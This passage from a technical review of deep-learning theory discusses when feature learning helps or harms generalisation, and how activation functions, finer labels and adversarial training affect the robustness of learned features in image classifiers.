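Over-alignment can do more harm on real images, because their variation is far from equal in all directions. Suppose the class means are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in the first coordinate and 0.3 in the second. A predictor along the class-mean direction misclassifies 25% of inputs, while one that uses only the second coordinate misclassifies 0.04%. More data would not help a network that stayed near the class-mean direction. This could contribute to the optimum on photographs, but it is a different cause from the sampling error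 in the theory.

*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes a related trade-off for kernel ridge regression with features from early in training. Feature learning counteracts the shrinkage caused by the ridge, which makes predictions more accurate on average over training sets but also more sensitive to the particular training set. Over-alignment to a noisy mean is an example of this sensitivity.

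### When a few directions are too few

*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) attributes the harm from feature learning to how few directions a network learns. Its experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures confirmed Geiger and colleagues' finding that fully connected networks do better in the lazy regime.

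Their simplest example is a constant function on a circle. A two-layer ReLU network without biases can represent it by spreading neurons evenly over all directions, so that their bumps average out. Feature learning instead concentrates the neurons in at most about as many directions as there are training examples. The resulting function matches the training points but has kinks and bumps between them, while the NTK gives a smoother function.

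For random targets on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, they derived how fast the squared test error falls with the number of examples $n$. If it falls as $n^{-b}$, then

$$b_{\text{NTK}} = \frac{\min\{2(d-1) + 2,\; 2\nu\}}{d-1}, \qquad b_{\text{features}} = \frac{\min\{(d-1) + 3,\; 2\nu\}}{d-1},$$

where $\nu$ measures the smoothness of the target. For rough targets, $2\nu$ is the smaller term in both formulas and the two methods improve at the same rate. For very smooth ones, the kernel improves faster whenever $d$ is above 2:

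| Dimension | Error reduction from ten times more data: NTK | Error reduction: learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000-fold | 316-fold |
| 5 | 316-fold | 56-fold |
| 10 | 167-fold | 22-fold |

The derivation is not fully rigorous in more than two dimensions, but numerical tests supported the exponents. Small initial weights also produced the sparse solutions on which the argument depends.

Images resemble the smooth targets in that a slight stretch or bend doesn't change what a picture shows. Petrini and colleagues deformed test images so that each pixel moved by about one position, and compared the change in the network's output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. On all three datasets, lazy networks were less sensitive to the deformations, relative to noise, than feature-learning networks. This supports their explanation but does not establish it, since they did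 not vary the sensitivity on its own.

The argument doesn't extend to convolutional networks, which become less sensitive to deformations as they learn features. Petrini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has explained why. Feature learning also helped their fully connected networks ignore uninformative pixels at the edges of images, but the loss of smoothness outweighed this benefit.

### How much features change and how useful they are

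*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, July 2025) makes the broader claim that the strength of feature learning is decoupled from its benefit, which it measures as the NTK's test error minus the network's. On staircase and multi-index functions, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the NTK's with more than about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, the NTK of a wide ResNet did about as well as the network with up to about 10,000 examples.

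They then asked whether common measures of feature-learning strength distinguish networks trained on real labels from networks trained on shuffled ones. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the NTK during training did not distinguish them. For a fully connected network on a staircase function, the kernel changed more with real labels, but multiplying the output by 100 removed this difference while hardly changing the test error. A measure based on the activations of the last hidden layer also failed to separate real from shuffled labels.

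A large change in the features therefore does not mean that the new features are useful. But shuffling the labels changes the task, so comparing real with shuffled labels does not show what happens when only the strength of feature learning changes.

The test with the larger multiplier comes closer to answering this question. If the network had become fully lazy, its error would have risen to that of the NTK. It didn't, so the network must still have been learning useful features. The result therefore shows a weakness in how the strength of feature learning was measured, rather than that feature learning was irrelevant.

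### More than two regimes

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that a single scale from lazy to rich hides differences in what networks learn. They look at the set of activations that a layer produces for each class, which they call a manifold. A manifold has an effective radius $R$, relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and an effective dimension $D$. Its capacity,

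$$\text{capacity} \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D},$$

measures how easily a linear classifier can separate many such sets in few dimensions.

In two-layer networks, moderately strong feature learning reduced both the radius and the dimension. Even stronger feature learning reduced the dimension further but increased the radius. If the radius doubles from 1 to 2, for example, the dimension has to fall from 10 to 6.25 to keep the capacity at 0.2. Two networks can therefore separate their classes equally well with quite different features.

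Stronger feature learning can make a network's features less useful for classes it wasn't trained on. Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 to their last hidden layer. As they increased the strength of feature learning, accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose and then dropped sharply. The drop came with an increase in the radius of the new classes' representations in VGG-11, and in their dimension in ResNet-18.

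Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, found a similar drawback when they made the initial outputs small by raising the softmax temperature. They tested how well a linear classifier could sort images from a different dataset using the network's last layer, compared with its best layer. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, raising the temperature increased the last layer's relative shortfall from 5% to 22% and reduced the number of independent directions in the network's outputs from 947 to 128. Such a network can still tell its own 1,000 classes apart, but it has lost much of the information that other tasks might need.

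### Which results conflict

Woodworth and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Petrini and colleagues, but the two are compatible because Woodworth's targets depend on a few coordinates, while Petrini's vary smoothly in all directions. Atanasov and colleagues used fresh data, while Yeom and colleagues used a fixed training set, and both groups recognise that this difference matters. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that whether an intermediate regime is best depends on the task.

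Yeom and colleagues and Chou and colleagues seem to disagree about CIFAR-10. One group found that accuracy eventually falls as feature learning strengthens, and the other that it keeps rising. However, the ranges of feature-learning strength they tested may barely overlap. Chou and colleagues already call feature learning "ultra-rich" when the inverse of their output scale is about 1, while the best inverse multiplier in Yeom and colleagues' CIFAR-100 example was 16. Göring and colleagues' broad claim is also hard to reconcile with that example, in which changing the multiplier and retuning the learning rate raised accuracy by six points.

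The deeper disagreement is about why feature learning can harm generalisation. More data should remove the harm if the cause is a noisy class mean, but should increase the kernel's relative advantage if the cause is a shortage of directions for fitting a smooth target. In the second case, with $d = 5$ for instance, the ratio of the feature-learning error to the kernel error grows as $n^{0.75}$.

An experiment on CIFAR-5m, which has five million synthetic images, could distinguish between these explanations. Experimenters would train fully connected and convolutional networks on subsets ranging from 5,000 images to the full set, vary the multiplier and learning rate for each, and compare networks at the same training loss. If over-alignment is the explanation, the best multiplier should fall steadily towards zero as the subset grows. If Petrini and colleagues' account is right, the fully connected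 networks should still do better in the lazy regime. The full dataset would also give a close estimate of the true class means, so they could check whether the networks that generalise worst are those whose neurons point towards the noise in their own training sample.

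## When are learned features robust?

A ReLU network trained on orthogonal clusters learns the class averages and becomes fragile, although it would be robust if its neurons aligned with the individual cluster centres. The fragility depends on which features the network learns, so feature learning alone does not explain it. Researchers have tried to steer training towards robust features by changing the activation function, the labels or the training examples.

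### An activation function that favours single centres

Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. The two-layer network then computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\, \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary ReLU network. For an input of length one, a larger $p$ multiplies each neuron's ordinary output by $\cos^{p-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the neuron's weight vector and the input. At 60 degrees, this reduces the output by half with $p = 2$ and by three quarters with $p = 3$.

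The same factor appears in the alignment phase. While the weights are small, a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards

$$c_p(w) = p \sum_{i:\, w \cdot x_i > 0} y_i \cos(w, x_i)^{p-1}\, x_i .$$

With $p = 1$, all active points pull equally hard. With a larger $p$, the points closest in angle pull hardest.

In the earlier example with two training points at right angles, both labelled $+1$, every ReLU neuron between the points settles at 45 degrees. With $p = 3$, the alignment equation becomes

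$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 3 \sin\theta \cos\theta\,(\sin\theta - \cos\theta).$$

This is negative below 45 degrees and positive above, so the average direction is now unstable. A neuron that starts at 40 degrees turns towards the first point, and one that starts at 50 degrees turns towards the second.

The borderline case is $p = 2$, where the two pulls cancel at every angle and the neurons don't turn. A network of squared ReLUs can represent the robust classifier, but in this example the alignment phase doesn't turn its neurons towards that classifier.

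Min and Vidal proved part of this for any number of orthogonal centres, using the centres themselves as training points. With ReLUs, a neuron that is close to its class average stays close throughout the alignment phase. With pReLUs and $p \ge 3$, a neuron that is not already close to the average never becomes close to it, and one that is close to a single centre stays close to that centre. In their experiment with ten noisy clusters, the neurons that contributed most to the output pointed along individual centres when $p = 3$. When they doubled the number of clusters, the ReLU network became more fragile, while the pReLU network remained robust.

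### Training that finds the most robust classifier

The 2024 paper left open whether training really ends at the robust classifier. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that it can. (A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, here the same noisy clusters around orthogonal centres of length one.)

They first showed that the limit of about 0.71 on the robust radius also holds when the clusters are noisy. An attack can move an input from a positive cluster halfway towards a negative centre, a distance of about 0.71. An input from that negative cluster with the same noise reaches the same point when moved halfway towards the positive centre. The classifier gives this point only one label, so at least one of the two attacks succeeds. If the classes have equal numbers of clusters, attacks of this size succeed on at least half of all inputs.

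The most accurate classifier for unaltered inputs gets arbitrarily close to this limit as the dimension grows. It assigns each input the class of the nearest cluster centre, apart from a small correction. Clean accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict on these data.

The main theorem is that, for tight enough clusters and any $p > 2$, gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a squared loss gets close to the pReLU classifier with one feature per centre. The trained network's robust radius is then close to 0.71, even though training used no perturbed examples.

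The theorem's conditions are strict. For ten clusters and noise of length 0.1, it requires initial weights of about $10^{-80}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each neuron must also start either inactive on all the centres of its class or clearly closer to one of them than to the others. Random neurons in high dimensions don't meet this condition because they are nearly perpendicular to every centre. In experiments in 1,000 dimensions, however, random initial weights of about $10^{-7}$ led to the same classifier. Moving the neurons slightly towards the centres beforehand only made them align sooner.

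Min and Vidal also tested alternatives on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. An ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a network with tanh activations and a linear classifier all failed to become robust. A network that cubed its ReLUs without dividing by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$ also failed, even though it can represent the same functions as the pReLU network. This is probably because, without the division, how fast a neuron turns depends on its size. If its input and output weights both start twice as large, it turns four times as fast, so a few neurons can start fitting the data before the rest have aligned.

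The pReLU network also failed when its initial weights were large. The clusters lie close to a space with one dimension per centre, and gradient descent hardly changes the part of a weight vector perpendicular to that space, so this part stays close to its random initial value. If it is large, an attacker can exploit it. Small initial weights therefore helped to make this network robust, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiments with ordinary ReLUs, networks learned the fragile averages only when the initial weights were small. Strong feature learning can make a network robust or fragile, depending on the directions that the activation function favours.

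### When the average becomes stable again

The pReLU results assume that the centres are exactly at right angles. In *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, Simsek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025) studied overlapping target directions, using a sum of $k$ neurons in which every pair of directions has cosine $\beta$. They proved that when $\beta$ exceeds a threshold of the form $c/(c + k)$, the average direction changes from a saddle point, which neurons leave, to a minimum, which attracts them.

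A short calculation gives the corresponding threshold for pReLU neurons. In the alignment phase, a positive neuron climbs the function $\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \mu_i)^p$ over directions $u$. Suppose that the $k$ centres in its class have cosine $\beta$ with each other and are at right angles to those of the other class. Expanding the function to second order around the average shows that the average is stable if

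$$(p - 1)(1 - \beta) < 1 + (k - 1)\beta, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad \beta > \frac{p - 2}{p - 2 + k}.$$

For $p = 3$, the threshold is 0.17 with five clusters per class and only 0.02 with 50. Overlap also makes the averaged classifier more robust, but only slightly at these values. At the threshold, its robust radius is 0.41 with five clusters and 0.14 with 50, while the best possible radius is still 0.71. For some overlaps, therefore, the average can attract pReLU neurons and still be fragile. Some neurons may still reach individual centres, because a stable average attracts only those that start close enough to it.

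A larger $p$ raises the threshold, to 0.14 for $p = 10$ with 50 clusters per class. But Min and Vidal warn that $p$ cannot be too large, because a neuron then responds only to inputs almost parallel to its weight vector and receives almost no gradient from the rest. The remedy may therefore work less well for classes made up of many similar groups, as photograph classes presumably are.

### Digits and photographs

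Min and Vidal trained pReLU networks with 500 hidden neurons to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits, after subtracting the average image and scaling the results to the same norm. Robustness increased with $p$, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLUs. The hidden activations also varied along more directions. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the networks did not become robust in the way the theory describes.

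The networks were also more robust when trained on all ten digit labels, a task in which the classes contain no labelled subgroups to average:

| Attack | $p = 1$ (ReLU) | $p = 2$ | $p = 3$ | $p = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| 0.05 per pixel | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 per pixel | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| Euclidean length 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
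| Euclidean length 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

The gains are large, though the attacks are weak compared with the 0.25 per pixel that Goodfellow and colleagues used. In most rows, robustness improves most when $p$ rises from 1 to 2, but in the two-point example nothing turns neurons towards single centres at these powers. The networks also started from weights of ordinary size, which the theory does not cover. Something other than neuron alignment probably explains much of the gain. A higher power flattens a neuron's response to inputs nearly perpendicular to its weights, so small changes to those inputs have less effect whatever features the neuron has learned.

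For photographs, Min and Vidal merged the 256 categories of the Caltech256 dataset into ten arbitrary classes. A ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet extracted features from each photograph, and a pReLU network with 2,000 hidden neurons learned the ten classes from these features. Again, both accuracy and robustness increased with $p$. However, as in Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the pretrained network had already grouped the pictures by category, so the result doesn't show that a pReLU network could find such groups in the pixels.

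### Labels for each cluster

Another way to prevent averaging is to give the network finer labels. Li and colleagues train a two-layer ReLU network to predict which of $K$ clusters an input came from. Each cluster has its own output, computed by its own small group of neurons, and a softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. They then classify the input as positive or negative by adding up the cluster probabilities in each class and choosing the class with the larger total.

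The first gradient step shows why this helps. If the initial probabilities are all about $1/K$, the step moves a neuron toward each training point from its own cluster with weight $1 - 1/K$, and away from each active point from any other cluster with weight $1/K$. With ten clusters, these signed weights are 0.9 and $-0.1$. With only two labels, points from every cluster in the class have equal weights of the same sign.

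Li and colleagues proved that each neuron becomes aligned with its own cluster centre, and that the resulting two-class classifier has the best possible robust radius up to a constant factor. The softmax limits the effect of small components, as biases do in other robust networks. Suppose that each output is 10 times the input's component along its centre. The attack that defeats the averaged classifier for ten clusters lowers the component along the correct centre from 1 to 0.9 and raises the five components of the other class to 0.1. The correct cluster then contributes $e^9$, or about 8,100, before normalisation, and the five wrong ones contribute $5e$, or about 14. The network still gives the correct class a probability of 99.8%.

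Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues describe another network that predicts every cluster correctly but remains fragile. Its neuron for cluster $j$ points along $\mu_j$ plus the sum of all the centres in the same class. For an input at $\mu_1$, the correct output is 2, the other outputs for the same class are 1 and those for the opposite class are 0. Pushing the input against all the centres at once, as before, makes the correct output equal to the wrong class's outputs at a radius of 0.53 for ten clusters and 0.20 for 100. This network also has almost zero training loss, so robustness depends on both the finer labels and gradient descent's tendency to learn the centres separately.

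The theorem requires about as many dimensions and examples as the one on feature averaging, but its guarantee begins only after about $K^8$ times as many steps. In practice the features separate much sooner. In the synthetic experiment with ten clusters, each neuron aligned mainly with its own centre within 100 steps. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained new final layers on a pretrained ResNet-18 with all ten CIFAR-10 labels.

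They also tried adversarial training on the synthetic clusters, using only the two class labels. Perturbations of length 40 worked best, close to the limit of 39 that any classifier can withstand on these data. The neurons partly separated the clusters, though less cleanly than with cluster labels, and the network was slightly less robust. Perturbed examples can thus provide some of the information missing from the coarse labels. The averages fit the unaltered examples perfectly but fail on the perturbed ones, so adversarial training pushes the network to change them.

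### Targets that depend on a few directions

In the cluster model, ordinary training of ReLU networks finds the wrong directions. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for targets that depend on a few directions $u_1, \dots, u_r$ of the input. They measure a predictor by its adversarial risk,

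$$\mathrm{AR}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\rho\| \le \delta} \big(f(x + \rho) - y\big)^2\Big],$$

the average squared error when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of length at most $\delta$ for each input. They proved that some predictor with the lowest possible adversarial risk uses only the $r$ relevant directions, the same ones needed for accurate predictions on unaltered inputs.

The proof compares any predictor $f$ with $h$, the average of $f$ over the irrelevant coordinates. Since $h$ depends only on the relevant coordinates, the worst attack on it moves only along relevant directions. Under the same attack, the output of $f$ is the output of $h$ plus a fluctuation that averages to zero, which can only increase the expected squared error. So $f$ is at least as vulnerable as $h$.

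The last step assumes that the label and the relevant coordinates are independent of all the other coordinates. Suppose instead that $y = x_1$ and that a second coordinate, $x_2$, always equals $3x_1$. The predictor $x_1$ is exact, but a perturbation of length 1 can change it by 1. The predictor $0.1x_1 + 0.3x_2$ is also exact, and the same size of perturbation can change it by only 0.32. The more robust predictor relies mostly on $x_2$, which does not appear in the formula for the label. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that this happens for correlated Gaussian inputs in general, unless the relevant direction is one of the principal directions of the data. It also happens with independent inputs if the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate instead of to the Euclidean length. Both problems arise with images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and most benchmarks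 limit the change per pixel.

Where the assumption holds, a network can learn its features by ordinary training and then use perturbed examples only to tune the output layer. For example, Damian and colleagues' large gradient step finds the directions with about $d^2$ examples. For a polynomial of a single direction, an algorithm that takes two gradient steps on each example needs only about $d$. The number of further examples needed for robust tuning does not depend on $d$. The attacks also take less computation, because the search can be limited to $r$ dimensions.

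Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues tested this with 100 neurons and inputs in 100 dimensions, on targets that applied a ReLU, a tanh or $\mathrm{He}_2$ to $u \cdot x$, the input's component along a single direction $u$. Ordinary training followed by adversarial training gave a clearly lower adversarial risk than adversarial training of all layers from random weights. Every step used new examples, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference. With perturbations of length 1, the attacker can shift $u \cdot x$ by as much as it typically varies, which probably makes $u$ harder to find during adversarial training.

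The lowest possible adversarial risk can still be high. For the target $y = u \cdot x$ with standard normal inputs, a linear predictor $s\,(u \cdot x)$ with slope $s$ between 0 and 1 has an adversarial risk of

$$(1 - s)^2 + \delta^2 s^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\delta s (1 - s).$$

For perturbations of length $\delta$ below about 0.8, the best slope is $s = 1$. At $\delta = 1$ the best slope is $s = ½$, with a risk of 0.90, which is only slightly lower than the risk of 1 for both $s = 1$ and a constant prediction of zero. The right direction is therefore the best one, but it doesn't make this target easy to predict under attack.

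### Where the two models agree

The theorem on relevant directions also applies to the orthogonal clusters, because the label depends only on the components along the $K$ centres and everything perpendicular to them is independent noise. Robust prediction therefore needs no directions outside the span of the centres, which is consistent with the robust pReLU classifier.

The averaged ReLU network meets this requirement but uses only two of the $K$ dimensions. Tuning its output layer cannot make it robust, because the attack on the averages brings inputs from both classes to the same pair of sums, and no function of these sums can then tell the classes apart. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues exclude such networks by requiring the first stage of training to find neurons that cover the whole relevant space.

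Whether ordinary training meets that requirement depends on the data. In Damian and colleagues' Gaussian model, a network that misses a relevant direction makes errors on unaltered inputs, so learning that direction reduces the loss. In the cluster model, the class averages are enough to classify unaltered inputs almost perfectly, so learning the other directions would barely reduce the loss.

### Small mixtures in otherwise good features

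A network can also be fragile because its neurons respond to too many directions. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) considered inputs that each combine a few features from a large set. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network produces neurons that mostly point along useful features but also have small components along many others. These small, dense mixtures hardly affect ordinary predictions, because each input contains few features, but an attacker can perturb an input along all the features in a mixture at once. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves the main features in place, which Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification.

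A mixture of features can be hard to notice when each unwanted feature has a small coefficient. Suppose that a neuron should respond only to $\mu_1$ but also has a coefficient of 0.03 on each of 1,000 other orthogonal features. If one of these features appears with strength 1, the neuron's input changes by only 0.03. But the mixture of all 1,000 has length $0.03\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.95$, so a perturbation of length 1 along it changes the input by 0.95.

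If the inputs were Gaussian, with all 1,000 features varying independently with variance 1, the same mixture would add a squared error of 0.9 to the neuron's input on ordinary examples, compared with 0.0009 when a single feature of strength 1 appears at a time. Removing the mixture would then substantially reduce the error in ordinary training. This helps explain why Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues can keep the hidden layer unchanged after ordinary training, while Allen-Zhu and Li need adversarial training to remove the mixture.

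Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that, for their data, no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or classifier based on the network's initial NTK can withstand perturbations as large as those the adversarially trained network withstands. This is strong theoretical evidence against blaming adversarial fragility on feature learning in general, because in this model the robust solution requires feature learning.

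An averaged neuron points equally along every centre in its class, so it has no main feature to purify. Training would instead have to split it into separate directions. The partial separation in Li and colleagues' adversarial training experiment looks more like this splitting than like feature purification.

In the later *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li assume that the data contain two kinds of features from the start. Robust features are strong but appear in few parts of an input, while non-robust ones are weak but appear in many. Ordinary training of a two-layer convolutional network learns mainly the non-robust features, because their many small contributions add up. Adversarial training suppresses the non-robust features and strengthens the robust ones. This is close to Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples, but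 adds a proof of how the training method determines which features the network learns.

The theory thus explains how adversarial training can help, but it assumes that the data contain robust alternatives. In the model of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, any of the relevant directions may instead be robust or not, and the tuning of the output layer determines how much the network relies on each.

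### From small models to real networks

These theories imply different remedies, so a practitioner would need to know which kind of data a task involves. If the relevant directions are few and independent of the rest of the input, ordinary training followed by robust tuning of the output layer should be enough. If classes consist of many separate groups, the hidden layer has to be trained with finer labels, a different activation function or perturbed examples. If inputs combine many sparse features, adversarial training has to update the hidden weights.

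In Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training worked better the longer the kernel could change, which is evidence in favour of changing the hidden layers. It also suggests that the theorem on output tuning describes a special case. The experiments don't contradict the theorem, because images violate its independence assumption.

The evidence that the other remedies work at scale is limited. Min and Vidal proved their result for a two-layer network, and in both of their papers they tested pReLUs only in such networks, sometimes on top of features from a pretrained model. Finer labels have more practical support. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which training object recognition models to identify each object's parts as well as its class made the models substantially more robust. But part labels may help for reasons other than separating clusters, such as directing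 the network towards shapes that are hard to alter.

Ordinary class labels are clearly not enough to make learned features robust, since Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network was trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels and still failed almost completely under attack. Training on labels for the groups within each class would be a stronger test, but nobody knows in advance what those groups are in a set of photographs.
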